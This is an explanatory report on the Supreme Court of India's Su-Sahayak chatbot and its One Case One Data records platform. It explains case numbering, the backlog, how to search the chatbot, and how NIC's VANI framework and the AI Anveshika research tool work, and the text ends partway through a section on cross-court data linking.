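# The Supreme Court of India's Su Sahay chatbot and One Case One Data platform

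## What the Supreme Court launched on 11 May 2026

On Monday 11 May 2026 the Chief Justice of India, Surya Kant, announced two digital tools from the bench of the Supreme Court of India in New Delhi. Su-Sahayak is a chatbot on the Court's website that helps visitors look up cases and navigate the Court's services. One Case One Data is a project to link the Supreme Court's case records with those of the High Courts, district courts, taluka courts and government departments. The Chief Justice was sitting with Justice Joymalya Bagchi, and according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court launches 'one case one data' system for judicial data access*, he spoke before they took up the day's cases.

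The same day, the Registry, the Court's administrative office, issued a circular titled *Launch of ‘Su-Sahayak’ Chatbot* (Supreme Court of India, 2026). It states that the chatbot's purpose is to help visitors reach services such as case status, hearing lists, orders and judgments. A short user manual follows, with five menus and the words "AI powered chatbot" on its cover. The National Informatics Centre (NIC), the Indian government's information technology agency, built the chatbot with the Registry.

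One Case One Data is less well documented than the chatbot. The circular does not mention it, so the account of its launch relies on press reports of what was said in court. Bar and Bench reported that the Chief Justice described a module that will fetch data automatically from other courts' databases and let users verify case information online. High Courts and government departments will get access in return, "as and when required". He credited the Registry and members of the Bar for the work on both tools, but in the reported remarks he named NIC only as the builder of the chatbot. The Court's website already had a working chatbot and a manual, but the Chief Justice spoke of One Case One Data mostly in the future tense. He announced that the project was beginning and gave no date by which every court would be connected.

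### The names

The Court's circular calls the chatbot "Su-Sahayak", but the news agency PTI called it "Su Sahay". PTI's report ran with that name in Nagaland Post's *CJI Surya Kant announces ‘One Case One Data’ initiative* and ThePrint's *CJI Surya Kant announces ‘One Case One Data’ initiative, launches AI chatbot* (2026), among other outlets. The two names are easy to confuse because in Hindi *sahayak* means a helper and *sahay* means help. The Court's own spelling also varies. The manual drops the hyphen in places, and in December 2026 the chat window on the Supreme Court of India's *Press Release* page was labelled "SuSahayak v1.0", above a credit to VANI, NIC's framework for building government chatbots. Anyone searching for news or documents about the tool should try all of these forms.

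The platform's name is "One Case One Data", not "One Case One Date", which would suggest a scheduling reform, such as a limit on how often a court may adjourn a hearing. The Chief Justice announced no such reform. Jain (2026), in *CJI Surya Kant Announces 'One Case, One Data' System*, puts a comma after "Case", and other reports leave it out.

### How a case reaches the Supreme Court

India has a single hierarchy of courts, and most disputes start near the bottom. A taluka is a subdivision of a district, and its court is among the lowest. Above that court is the district court, then one of the country's 25 High Courts, then the Supreme Court.

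If two farmers quarrel over a strip of land, one might sue the other in the taluka court. The loser can appeal to the district court, which can review both the facts and the law. A further appeal goes to the High Court, but in an ordinary civil suit the High Court will hear it only if it raises a substantial question of law. The farmer who loses there can ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal through a special leave petition, which the judges may refuse. Not every case goes through all these courts. High Courts hear many challenges to government action directly, and the Supreme Court has original jurisdiction over some cases, such as disputes between states. But special leave petitions, which rest on the Court's broad discretion under Article 136 of the Constitution, now crowd its docket, according to the Supreme Court Observer (2026), a publication that tracks the Court's work.

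By the time the farmers' dispute reaches New Delhi, four courts have each given it their own case number. A petition to the Supreme Court must also identify the decision it challenges, so the Registry depends on details held by another court. The Chief Justice probably had this in mind when he spoke of verifying case information online.

The Registry's staff receive filings, check them for defects, keep the records and list cases before the judges. An Advocate-on-Record (AOR) is a lawyer who has passed the Supreme Court's examination and whom the Court identifies by an AOR code. Other advocates may argue a case, but only an AOR may file it on a client's behalf. A litigant without a lawyer can file in person. The people who look up a Supreme Court case therefore range from an AOR's clerk with dozens of files to a farmer with one, who may not know which of several numbers to type.

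### Diary numbers, CNR numbers and cause lists

Three terms recur in the chatbot's menus, and the Registry does not define any of them in its manual.

The Registry gives each filing a diary number on receipt. The number is paired with a year because the count restarts each January. Once the Registry has accepted and registered the matter, the case also gets a case number, made up of a case type, a serial number and a year.

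The Case Number Record (CNR) number comes from the eCourts system, the national software for courts. Calcutta High Court's *Case Number Record* explains that it was meant to prevent the ambiguity of older case numbers, such as "OS 1/2016", which could mean the first civil suit of 2016 in any lower civil court. The CNR number has 16 characters, which encode the state, district and court establishment, followed by a serial number and the year, so that no two cases in the country share one. Vikaspedia's public guide, *How to check court case status online in India*, tells users to type it without spaces or hyphens.

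Each CNR number is unique to a case in a particular court. When the losing farmer appeals to the High Court, the appeal is a new case and gets a new CNR number, which contains nothing to link it to the original case.

A cause list is the published list of cases that a court will hear on a given day ("cause" is an old legal word for a case). Litigants and lawyers use it to check whether they need to be in court that day, and in which courtroom.

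### The systems already in place

Both tools build on earlier work under the eCourts project, a national programme that has been computerising India's courts since 2011 and is now in its third phase. IANS's *e-Courts Mission Mode Project speeds up disposal of cases* (2026) summarises a government factsheet on the three phases. The first, from 2011 to 2015, computerised more than 14,000 courts and built the basic networks. The second, from 2015 to 2023, added online filing, a national database of cases, and help centres called e-Sewa Kendras, where staff assist people with digital court services. The third, from 2023 to 2027, aims for paperless courts, better data exchange between justice institutions, and the use of AI.

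Indian sources give sums of money in crore (10 million) and many of the case counts in lakh (100,000). The government has set aside Rs 7,210 crore (72.1 billion rupees) for the third phase. Bar and Bench reported in February 2025 that Rs 53.57 crore (about 536 million rupees) of this, or about 0.74 per cent, was for "Future Technological Advancement", the component that covers AI, blockchain and other new technology until 2027. The government reply to Parliament that gave this figure also listed chatbots for litigants among the uses of AI in the courts. Su-Sahayak may have drawn on this money, but neither the circular nor the launch reports mention its cost or source of funding.

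Two pieces of the eCourts project matter most for One Case One Data. The first is the Case Information System (CIS), the software district and subordinate courts use to manage their cases. The National Informatics Centre (NIC) says it covers a case from filing through scrutiny, registration, listing and proceedings to disposal. NIC writes the core of the program, and each High Court may develop the outer parts to suit its needs. The High Courts run their own version. This makes local adaptation easy, but two courts may record the same thing differently, which makes their records harder to join.

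The other component is the National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG), a public database of pending and decided cases that draws on the courts' own systems. The courts update it daily, and visitors can trace the figures down to individual cases, according to the National Government Services Portal's *National Judicial Data Grid (District and Taluka Courts of India)*. The Supreme Court was the last tier to join, under then Chief Justice Dhananjaya Chandrachud, and announced at the time that all three tiers of the judiciary were now on the grid (Supreme Court of India, 2024).

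On launch day, the Chief Justice told the courtroom that all the data would be integrated for the first time. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the NJDG, which had already put figures from every tier on one public portal. But the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes the NJDG as having three separate dashboards, for the Supreme Court, the High Courts and the district courts. Readers can use them to count cases at each level. The Chief Justice promised to connect the levels, so that a judge or an official with one case open can see its earlier history in the courts below. If the project does this, the "first time" claim is fair.

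### The backlog

The Supreme Court launched both tools when India's courts had more than 50 million undecided cases. The table shows the NJDG counts that the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, gave Parliament on two occasions. The year-end figures come from IANS's *Over 4.76 crore court cases pending across India* (2026), and the later ones from Thyagarajan's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*.

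| Level | 31 December 2025 | Late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| District and subordinate courts | 4,76,57,328 (47.66 million) | 4.98 crore (49.8 million) |
| High Courts | 63,66,023 (6.37 million) | 63.76 lakh (6.38 million) |
| Supreme Court | 92,101 | 95,936 |

The headline on the first of these reports is misleading because 4.76 crore counts only cases in district and subordinate courts. Courts at all levels had about 5.41 crore (54.1 million) pending cases at the end of 2025. In July 2026 the minister put the total at 5.64 crore, according to The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026). In November, Mohanty (2026) put it above 5.8 crore (58 million) in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*.

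The Supreme Court's backlog fell by 394 cases in May, the month of the launch, according to the Supreme Court Observer (2026). It then jumped over the summer, standing at 95,718 in July and 94,639 at the end of August, Supreme Court Observer's *August 2026* (2026) reports. By October it had reached a record of more than 96,000, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Court Data*. These changes are not evidence of the two tools' effect, because the summer rise coincided with the weeks when the Court sits only in part, and neither tool decides cases.

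The count of pending cases in district and subordinate courts grew by 5.84 per cent over the three years to December 2025, and by roughly another 21 lakh (2.1 million) cases in the next seven months. It should have fallen if, as the government stated in the factsheet that IANS reported, courts have consistently disposed of more cases than people file each year. One possible explanation is that courts are still entering old paper files into the database, which would raise the count without any new dispute. Whatever the cause, the NJDG measures what courts have recorded, and One Case One Data will have to work with the same records.

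Cases wait mainly for reasons other than missing information. According to The New Indian Express, the causes Meghwal listed include the complexity of the facts and the cooperation of lawyers, investigators and witnesses. Mohanty points to vacant posts, including more than 7,300 in the district judiciary. Checking a lower court's record faster might save the Registry some days on a filing, but it will not add judges. In his reported remarks, the Chief Justice spoke of better case management, accuracy and transparency, but set no target for the backlog.

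### Whom each tool serves

According to a PTI report in Nagaland Post, the Chief Justice called the chatbot a simple interface through which citizens could get guidance on the Supreme Court's essential services. Its case-status menu covers only cases before the Supreme Court, which made up fewer than two in every thousand of the country's pending cases at the end of 2025. A litigant whose suit is still in a taluka court has to check its status elsewhere, usually on the eCourts website.

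One Case One Data covers every level of court, but the Chief Justice announced it mainly as a tool for courts and government. "While sitting in Supreme Court, we'll have all complete details", he said, according to Bar and Bench, referring to judges. Taluka courts would be able to connect to the Supreme Court in turn, and High Courts and government departments would get access where they needed it. He did not mention a login for litigants or their lawyers. A member of the public can check the chatbot by typing in a diary number and comparing the answer with the Court's website, but may never see the linked record of their case that officials read in One Case One Data. They would then learn of a wrong entry only when it had consequences, such as a query from the Registry about a High Court order from somebody else's case.

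## How to find a case, a hearing or a procedure with the chatbot

Su-Sahayak appears as a small rotating icon at the bottom right of the Supreme Court of India's website. Clicking it opens a chat window with five buttons: Case Status, Cause List, Orders and Judgments, E-Services, and FAQ. According to the user manual that came with the Court's launch circular, each button leads to a short series of choices. The user picks a way to search, types a number or a name, and reads the answer. A Home button leads back to the start. The window also has an "Ask" box, visible on the Court's *Accessibility* page, but the manual explains only the buttons, so they are the better place to start when looking for a case.

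### Case Status

This button finds a case pending before the Supreme Court. According to the manual, it shows the Bench (the judge or judges assigned to the case), the stage the case has reached, and the date of the latest order. That list does not include the next hearing date, which many litigants will want. SCC Online's *Supreme Court Launches 'Su‑Sahayak' to Ease Public Access to Court Services* (2026) called the status "real-time", a word the Registry did not use in the manual.

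There are five ways to search.

| What the user enters | When to choose it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diary number and year | Whenever the user has it. The number exists even before the Registry registers the case. | The user types the year of the registered case instead of the year of filing. |
| Case type, number and year | The user has a registered number, for instance from an order or a cause list. | The type and number change when a petition becomes an appeal. |
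| High Court, district court or state agency case details | The user knows only the number of the case in the court below. | The Registry recorded the earlier case differently, or the user picks the wrong court or bench. |
| CNR number | The user has the full 16-character code and can copy it exactly. | One character is wrong, or the code belongs to the case in the lower court. |
| Party name | The user has no number at all. | The name is common, or the Registry spelled it another way. |

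The third option accepts a lower court's case number, but only to find the Supreme Court case that arose from it. The Bench, stage and order date in the answer all belong to the Supreme Court case. Someone whose suit is still in a district court will probably get nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the suit has vanished. They can check it on the eCourts website. According to Arulmozhiselvi (2022), in *Electronic Case Management Tools (ECMT) for Advocates*, users looking for a High Court case choose the High Court and then its bench, while those looking for a district or taluka case choose the state, the district and the court complex. They can then search by case number, party name or advocate, among other details.

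A case's diary number and its case number can carry different years, which makes it easy to search with the wrong one. In early November 2026, the judgments on the Supreme Court of India's home page included civil appeal number 14175 of 2026, with the diary number 58317 of 2024. Anyone who typed that diary number with the year 2026 would be asking about a different filing. The years probably differ because of how appeals begin. The Supreme Court of India's *Handbook on Practice and Procedure and Office Procedure* (2017) explains that a special leave petition becomes an appeal once the judges grant leave. The case then has a new type and number, so the old petition number may no longer identify it. The diary number appears to stay the same, so it is worth writing on the front of the file.

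The Supreme Court case and the High Court case each have their own CNR number, so it is easy to enter the wrong one. On the legal website order.law, the *Case Snapshot* for a case with diary number 20283 of 2014 lists the Supreme Court CNR number SCIN010202832014, which contains the diary number and year. The Registry does not state in the manual whether the chatbot also accepts a lower court's CNR number. A litigant who has only the High Court's CNR number can try it and, if the chatbot finds nothing, can use the third option in the table with the High Court's case number.

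Party names are best left as a last resort because they can be recorded inconsistently. The same Supreme Court home page had "State of Uttarkhand" for Uttarakhand and "The State of A.P." for Andhra Pradesh. One name began with "Sau.", a Marathi honorific for a married woman. Others carried a note that the party had died and legal representatives had taken over, and one party appeared only as "XXX". If the first spelling fails, it makes sense to try the surname alone, then initials, then the other side's name. Where one side is a state government, the private party's name is the better search term, since a state has many cases before the Court at any time.

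### Cause List

The second button searches the lists of coming hearings by AOR code, diary number, party name or case number. A lawyer's office can use the AOR code to check all its cases in one search, while a litigant with one case does better with the diary number. The manual describes the result only as the relevant cause list details, without stating which lists the chatbot searches or how many days ahead it looks.

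The Court publishes several lists of upcoming hearings. Under the Supreme Court Rules, as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 7(2) in Supreme Court Rules, 2013*, the Registrar issues a weekly list at the end of each week for the next week, and a daily list at the end of each day for the next day. There are also advance and supplementary lists. A case missing from Monday's search can therefore still come up on Thursday. The time to check is the evening before a hearing. According to Supreme Court Observer's *The Supreme Court's authority stems from the Constitution of India, 1950*, the full list includes the Bench, the courtroom, the names of the case and the advocates, and the item number, which shows the order in which the judges will take the cases.

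The Registry sorts the cases under headings. *Frequently Asked Question for Advocates/Litigants* (2024), a guide on the Court's website, explains them. "Fresh for Admission" means the judges have not yet called on the other side to respond. "After Notice" means they have, but have not admitted the case. Being on the list does not guarantee a hearing that day. According to the guide, a fresh case that the judges do not reach goes into the following week's list, while an after-notice case normally waits six weeks.

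Before travelling to Delhi, a litigant should open the daily list, because it can contain warnings that a short chat answer may leave out. The Supreme Court of India put one above the Chief Justice's cases in its *Daily Cause List* (2025) for 12 November 2025. It ruled out adjournments in items 101 to 105 and warned that it would decide them in the parties' absence if nobody represented them. The Court can also change a list after publishing it. On 5 November 2026 it posted a notice deleting cases from one courtroom's list for the next day, and on 6 November it posted another about changes in four courtrooms that same day.

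### Orders and Judgments

To find a daily order or a judgment, the user first chooses between the two. A daily order records what the judges did on one day, such as adjourning the case or asking the other side to reply. A judgment gives their reasoned decision. The user can search for daily orders by diary number, case number or order date, and the chat ends with a download link. The manual doesn't list the search terms for judgments.

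The first button, Case Status, gives the date of the latest order but, according to the manual, not its contents. A user who sees a new date there can use it here to find and read the order. The order may not appear immediately. Most of the judgments on the Supreme Court of India home page in early November 2026 appeared on the day the judges gave them, but one dated 2 November appeared only on 5 November.

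### E-Services and FAQ

The last two buttons deal with procedure, so they don't require a case number. Under E-Services, the user picks a service and gets an explanation of how to use it. The manual lists three services: certified copies, online appearance (a portal where advocates and litigants register that they are attending a virtual hearing) and RTI (requests for information from public bodies under the Right to Information Act, 2005). Nothing in the manual suggests that a user can finish an application inside the chat. An RTI request, for example, goes through a separate portal, where the Supreme Court of India issues a registration number that the applicant should keep.

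The FAQ button covers the Court's calendar, court fees, guidelines for AORs, and the rules for virtual and hybrid hearings, in which some people attend by video. For a specific case, two calculators on the Court's website are more useful than the FAQ's general answers. One calculates the court fee after the user enters the type and category of case, and the other calculates limitation, the legal time limit for filing.

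### A worked example

This example is invented, and its case numbers are deliberately too high to be real. Kamala Shinde won a land dispute on 12 August 2026, when the Nagpur bench of the Bombay High Court dismissed her neighbour Ganesh Kale's Second Appeal No. 99412 of 2021. In early December she hears that Kale has gone to the Supreme Court. She has only the High Court case number, and she wants to know whether he has filed an appeal, when the judges will hear it, and how to get a certified copy of any order.

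She clicks Case Status and chooses the option for High Court details. The manual does not set out each field, but she should have the High Court, bench, case type, case number and year ready. The bench matters because a High Court that sits in several cities can use the same case number in more than one of them. The chatbot finds a case, names two judges and gives 27 November 2026 as the date of the latest order, so Kale has filed and the judges have already made at least one order.

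She now needs to confirm that this is her case, which she can do on the Court's ordinary Case Status page. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Citizen's Charter* (2025), that page covers pending and decided cases, shows the next hearing date, and lists orders by date. It accepts a case number, a diary number, a party's name or an advocate's name. Arulmozhiselvi also describes a search by court or tribunal, which would let Shinde use the High Court number again, though that guide shows an earlier version of the website. Shinde searches for "Kale", finds the petition, and notes its diary number, 99001 of 2026. The page gives 15 January 2027 as the next hearing date.

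Back in the chatbot, she chooses Orders and Judgments, then Daily Order, and enters the diary number. The order she downloads is the best check that she has found the right case. Supreme Court orders in such petitions normally identify the judgment under challenge near the top, with its date and the High Court's case number. If these match her own papers, the case is hers and not one involving another Kale. The order also shows that the judges issued notice, which means they want to hear from her before deciding whether to take the appeal.

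The January date is provisional. On the evening of 14 January, Kale should use the Cause List button with the diary number, then open the daily list and look for late notices. The Registry also e-mails cause lists to litigants whose addresses it received at filing, but her lawyer filled in those forms, so she should not count on getting one.

For the certified copy, she clicks E-Services and then the certified-copies option. The application goes through a separate system, which the Supreme Court of India's *e-Copying* manual describes. Parties to a case, their AORs and advocates who have appeared in it may apply. As a first-time user, Shinde has to enter a code sent to her phone, record a short video in which she says her name, date of birth and another code, take a photograph, and upload proof of identity. She can then find the case by diary number and select the order.

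An ordinary certified copy costs Rs 10 plus Re 1 a page, according to that undated manual. A three-page order would cost Rs 13, or Rs 18 if urgent, before postage. She can collect it at the counter or have it sent by Speed Post. The first digital copy is free and arrives by e-mail, but the manual calls it an "authenticated" copy and lists certified copies separately. Before choosing the free one, she should ask whoever needs the document which kind they will accept. If she can't complete the online identity check, she can use Form 29, the paper application on the Supreme Court of India's *Forms* page. The Copying Section's telephone number is 011-23112081, according to the Court's *Contact Us* page.

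If she needs a copy of the High Court's August judgment, the Supreme Court's copying service is the wrong office. Vikaspedia's *Court certified copy delayed* advises applicants to follow the rules of the court concerned, which here means applying to the Bombay High Court.

### When the chatbot finds nothing

Suppose instead that Shinde's first search had returned no results. Kale might not have appealed, but the empty result would be weak evidence of that.

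He may have filed too recently. According to *Frequently Asked Question for Advocates/Litigants*, the Registry generates a diary number only after the filer has dealt with basic objections and any shortfall in court fees, so papers can reach the Court before they have a searchable number. Or he may not have filed yet. A litigant generally has 90 days from a High Court's judgment to file a special leave petition, and the judges can excuse a delay. In Kale's case the 90 days run to 10 November, so an October search that found nothing would have proved very little.

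He may also have filed a petition with defects, such as a missing annexure. Supreme Court Observer explains that the Registry treats such a filing as an "unregistered case" until the party corrects the defects. The filing has no regular case number until then, so he cannot find it by case number but might find it by diary number.

A search may come up empty because the petition has already been decided. The chatbot's manual mentions only pending cases, and judges dismiss many special leave petitions after a hearing of a few minutes. If they had dismissed Kale's in November, Shinde would have won again, and the chatbot might show her nothing. This is the strongest reason to repeat any empty search on the ordinary Case Status page, which includes decided cases.

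A search can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a mistyped year, the wrong High Court bench, a clerk's different spelling or a website that is down. The Supreme Court of India gave notice of network downtime from 8 to 12 November 2026. A careful user changes one detail at a time, tries the other party's name, and repeats the search a few days later. If the ordinary page finds a case that the chatbot missed, the chatbot is at fault. In its chatbot disclaimer, the Supreme Court asks users to report errors by e-mail and warns that the information may be out of date and that the original records prevail wherever the two differ. The disclaimer is undated and does not mention Su-Sahayak, but the warning is sensible for any tool of this kind.

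### Information and legal advice

Under the same disclaimer, the chatbot's contents are general information, not advice, and users should not rely on them in making a decision. General information covers how the Court's procedures work, while advice concerns what a particular person ought to do. "How do I apply for a certified copy?" has the same answer for everyone in the same position. The answer to "Should I oppose this petition, or settle with my neighbour?" depends on the facts, the law, and how much risk and expense Shinde can bear.

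Some questions that look procedural need legal advice. The 90-day limit is information, but whether the judges are likely to excuse Kale for missing it is a question for a lawyer, because the answer depends on his reasons and on earlier decisions. The words of an order are also information, but working out what they permit may require advice. If the judges had ordered both sides to maintain the "status quo", Shinde would need advice before she put up a fence, and a chatbot's paraphrase would be a poor defence if the fence breached the order.

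Another example is a caveat, a notice that a person lodges with the Court so that it makes no order without hearing them first. The Supreme Court of India's Charter lists it among the services on the Court's website. If Shinde had found no petition in September, she might have considered lodging one. Explaining how to do so would be ordinary procedural help, but telling her that she needs a caveat would be advice.

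The five buttons, as the manual describes them, do not cover legal research, drafting a petition, predicting a result or explaining why a judge ruled a certain way. They also leave out office reports, which contain the Registry's updates and remarks on a case and have a separate place on the Court's website. A party who needs an urgent hearing has to apply for one and, in the most pressing cases, raise it before the judges. People who cannot afford a lawyer can apply to the Supreme Court Legal Services Committee, which helps those kept from the Court by poverty or other disadvantage. Shinde, with notice issued and a date in January, should see a lawyer or the committee well before the hearing.

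## How the chatbot produces its answers

Neither the Court nor the National Informatics Centre (NIC) has published a technical description of Su-Sahayak, so the evidence about its design is mostly labels. The user manual has an "AI powered" label on its cover but describes only option buttons and input fields. The chat window on the Court's website is labelled "SuSahayak v1.0" and "AI Assistant Powered by VANI", as seen below the Supreme Court of India's *eCommittee, SCI in collaboration with NALSA & DOJ, GoI organised ‘Flag-Off Ceremony’* (2026). The chatbot also won a 2026 e-governance award in the AI category. NIC's award page, *Digital e-Governance Award to Su-Sahayak*, lists the ranks of three team members and gives no technical detail.

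"AI powered" is weak evidence of how a chatbot works, because NIC has long used the term broadly. *Chatbot Framework for e-Gov* (2018), an early account of VANI in NIC's magazine, Informatics, described chatbots as the easiest kind of AI to build and counted programs that follow only simple written rules as chatbots. On launch day, the Chief Justice called Su Sahay "an assistance chatbot", according to the PTI report in ThePrint, and the phrase "Artificial Intelligence-powered" was PTI's.

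In its circular, the Court also promises "prompt-based guidance", which probably means that the chatbot guides the user through a series of choices. The phrase may suggest a language model, since people call the instructions they type into one "prompts", but in the manual the chatbot prompts the user, for instance to click the Home button. In August 2026 the Chief Justice described the tool as a conversational platform, LiveLaw reported, but the reported remarks do not explain what happens when someone types a question.

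### How VANI works

VANI (Virtual Assistance by NIC) is a framework that lets NIC build many different chatbots from the same parts. In a brochure on its work in Odisha, the National Informatics Centre (2025) recommends this kind of software for user queries "that are repetitive in nature". NIC first used VANI in 2018 for such queries, to run the help desk where government staff reported problems with e-mail and networks.

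According to Informatics, a message to the help desk went through three layers. The user typed into a chat window, where the business logic (the rules written for that service) checked the input and handled errors. A middle layer then passed the message to the engine and returned the result. The engine assigned the message to an intent, or category of request, by first choosing a broad problem, such as e-mail, and then a narrower one, such as a request for a new account. It could also keep track of context, so a user who had mentioned e-mail did not have to repeat it.

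After the engine chooses an intent, the chatbot needs an answer to show the user. *BYOB* (Lohat, Philip and Dasgupta, 2021) described a tool that let officials build a VANI chatbot without writing code. Officials could add a web link, a PDF or a call to the department's own system to the chatbot's answers. If the call returns the status of an application, for example, the engine only has to recognise that the user wants a status, and the department's database supplies it.

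If the engine could not place a message in any category, the middle layer transferred the chat to a human agent.

The engine has changed since then. In 2021 the bot builder worked with Dialogflow, Google's service for recognising intents, and the National Informatics Centre (NIC) planned to add other platforms, including one of its own. An older version of NIC's AI page, *Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence*, lists an in-house language-processing engine and 20 chatbots. The current page, *Centre of Excellence in AI*, also describes the engine as in-house. The 2021 article therefore does not show that Su-Sahayak sends litigants' questions to Google.

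The current page also lists a logger, transfer to a human agent, text translation for 22 Indian languages, and voice in nine languages. NIC offers these options to government bodies, and the list does not show which ones the Supreme Court chose. The page reports more than 1.35 crore (13.5 million) hits on VANI in the 2024–25 financial year, before Su-Sahayak's launch. It gives the same figure for NIC's text-analysis services, so this may be a combined total.

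### Three designs and their errors

A court can build a chatbot with fixed menus, intent classification, a generative model or a combination of these, and each can answer the same question wrongly in a different way. In this invented example, Imtiaz Ansari lost a tenancy case in a High Court on 3 September 2026. On 20 November he asks, "I lost in the High Court in September. Can I still go to the Supreme Court?" His 90-day period for filing a special leave petition ends on 2 December.

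**Fixed menus.** The chatbot shows buttons, and each one leads to more buttons, a stored text or a search form. Ansari tries the case-status button, but it requires case details, and he has not yet filed a case in the Supreme Court. He then tries the FAQ, which in this example covers fees and holidays but not time limits. He cannot find his answer because nobody foresaw the question, but he knows this and can ask a lawyer or look elsewhere on the website. The Court's staff can read every stored answer before publishing it, and the same buttons always lead to the same text.

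**Intent classification.** Here Ansari types his question. The engine is trained on example messages that people have labelled by intent, and it picks the most likely intent for his message. Suppose many of the examples labelled "case status" mention a High Court and few of those labelled "time limits" do. The engine chooses "case status". The chatbot then asks for his High Court case number, searches for a Supreme Court case that arose from it, and correctly reports "no record found". Only the classification was wrong, but Ansari may take the reply to mean that he cannot appeal.

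More labelled examples would make this mistake rarer, and the chatbot could ask him to confirm the category before it searches. A human agent might not help, because the 2018 version of VANI transferred a user when the engine failed to find a category, so a message put in the wrong category with high confidence would not have reached an agent.

A chatbot can accept typed questions without classifying intents in this way. NICCI, a separate chatbot service built by the Rajasthan office of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), accepts typed messages and, according to NIC, selects the reply that scores highest under a set of written rules.

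A **generative chatbot** uses a language model to compose a new reply, drawing on patterns in its training text and on any documents its developers supply. Ansari might read that he had 30 days to appeal and that the deadline passed on 3 October. The reply looks plausible because 30 days is the limit for many appeals in the lower courts. If he believes it, he will give up even though he still has 12 days to appeal.

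A good model with the Court's rules in front of it would usually get this right. It could also understand clumsy wording and add that the judges can excuse a delay, which a menu might not mention. But its wrong answers would read just like correct ones. *AI for Justice* (2026), a report by DAKSH, an Indian research organisation that studies the courts, lists such hallucinations among the threats to judicial legitimacy. The Supreme Court has already encountered this problem in a case where a trial court relied on AI-generated judgments that did not exist. Lokmat Times reported that the judges said a decision based on fake judgments was not merely an error but "would be a misconduct".

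A chatbot can also search by meaning without composing any text. Informatics (2025) describes Jigyasa, another NIC assistant, which collects a website's contents, finds relevant passages by keyword and by meaning, and can run without a language model.

Based on the Registry's description in the manual, Su-Sahayak's case searches appear to be fixed menus connected to a database. The user clicks a button, fills in a field and gets a record back, which requires no language model. This inference is based on a few pages of instructions and covers only the buttons. The "Ask" box could use any of the three designs.

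### When the record itself is wrong

A status lookup can mislead people even if the software writes no text of its own. In the simplest version, the program sends a diary number to a database, receives the details of the case, and puts them into a template, so the answer repeats any errors or omissions in the record.

Court staff sometimes update the record late. If the judges adjourn a case on a Tuesday and the staff enter the order on Thursday, anyone who checks on Wednesday will still see the date of the previous order. If the chatbot reads a copy of the database that the Court refreshes only from time to time, it could lag behind the ordinary Case Status page even after the staff have updated the record.

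A late record is updated after a day or two, but a mistaken one stays wrong until somebody notices. If a clerk enters the wrong High Court case number for a petition, a search by the right number may find nothing, and a search by the wrong number will return someone else's case. A better language model would not fix either problem, because the Registry has to correct the record. DAKSH lists the limitations of underlying datasets separately from hallucinations.

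The Court's chatbot disclaimer doesn't show how the chatbot was designed, even though its rule that the original records prevail over the chatbot fits this kind of error well. Its wording is largely standard. The *Disclaimer* on the National Legal Services Authority (NALSA) website is nearly identical, and both texts exclude liability for "financial tools" on the site. The Supreme Court of India mainly replaced "Site" with "Chatbot" and did not mention AI or generated text.

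### AI Anveshika, the research tool for judges

The National Informatics Centre (NIC) runs a generative service for the courts called AI Anveshika, which is a different product from Su Sahay. According to NIC, AI Anveshika uses open-source language models on local servers and is set up to answer questions about Supreme Court rulings since 1950. It can also summarise a single document, such as a petition, and answer questions about it. In 2025, NIC said the service's answers were in English.

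Anveshika uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. NVIDIA, which supplied the hardware, describes the steps for a search assistant for Supreme Court judges in an undated page titled *How India's National Informatics Centre Is Modernizing the Indian Judiciary With AI*. The page does not name Anveshika, but the description matches.

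The system converts the Court's judgments into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and stores them in a database. If a judge asks when the Court has excused a late appeal, for example, the software retrieves the material closest in meaning to the question. A second model sorts the results by relevance. The language model then receives the question and the most relevant results, and writes an answer that comes with the judgments it drew on.

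This reduces but does not eliminate the risk of invented text. The search can miss the leading case, or the model can misstate what a judgment decided. A judge can open the judgment and check, but Ansari would find that much harder, so a design that is reasonable for judges may serve the public poorly.

It is not clear how widely judges use these tools. Indian Infrastructure's *Government push accelerates adoption of AI tools across India* (2025) described a search engine that lets judges scan all Supreme Court judgments back to 1950. The NVIDIA page describes access for all the Court's judges as still to come. In July 2026 the law minister told Parliament that NIC's Legal Research Analysis Assistant was still in pilot testing, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). NIC's 2025 brochure describes a research tool that the judiciary built on Anveshika. The two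 may be the same tool, but neither source connects them.

NIC lists VANI and Anveshika as separate services, and none of these documents links Anveshika to Su-Sahayak. NIC could still have added a language model to the chatbot.

### What the Court and NIC have not published

- **Language model.** They have not disclosed whether Su-Sahayak uses one, which one, or for which answers. The manual promises guidance on e-services "depending upon the type of question", which could mean stored text or generated text.
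- **Typed questions.** There is no account of how the chatbot interprets words typed into the "Ask" box, what it does when it cannot interpret them, or whether it remembers earlier messages. Until there is one, a typed answer about a deadline or a fee needs checking against the Court's rules.
- **Handover to a person.** VANI supports this, but the Court would have to provide staff to take over the chats. The manual mentions no such staff, and tells users only to return to the main menu or start a new query.
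- **Logs.** NICCI stores the questions it cannot answer, which helps its developers improve it. Nobody has stated what Su-Sahayak stores, for how long, or who can read it. In a version of the Supreme Court of India's *Privacy Policy* from before the launch, the Court states that its website does not automatically capture names or phone numbers, but makes an exception for information that users choose to provide. A party's name typed into a search field could fall under that exception.
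- **Source of the records.** The manual does not identify the database behind the status answers or state how often it is updated. Without that, a user who gets different answers from the chatbot and the Case Status page cannot tell whether the chatbot has a fault or is reading an older copy.
- **Languages and voice.** NIC offers both translation and speech with VANI, but the circular and manual do not mention either for Su-Sahayak.
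- **Versions.** The chat window is labelled "v1.0", but there is no public list of changes. If NIC replaced the engine tomorrow, users might see the same five buttons and have no way of knowing.

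## How records of one dispute are linked across courts

Under One Case One Data, the Supreme Court's software copies the details of a judgment under challenge from the database of the court that issued it, so staff do not have to type in the case number, parties, date and similar details. Much less is public about the Chief Justice's other two promises, online verification and reciprocal access for High Courts and government departments.

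On launch day, the Registry described the copying in a second circular, the Supreme Court of India's *Automated Case Information Retrieval and Entry in ICMIS* (2026). According to the circular, ICMIS, the Court's case-management software, "is now upgraded" to fetch data automatically from the databases of High Courts and district courts. It also takes police-station details and first information reports (FIRs), the police records that open criminal investigations, from government data. The Registry's Section I-B enters the fetched data.

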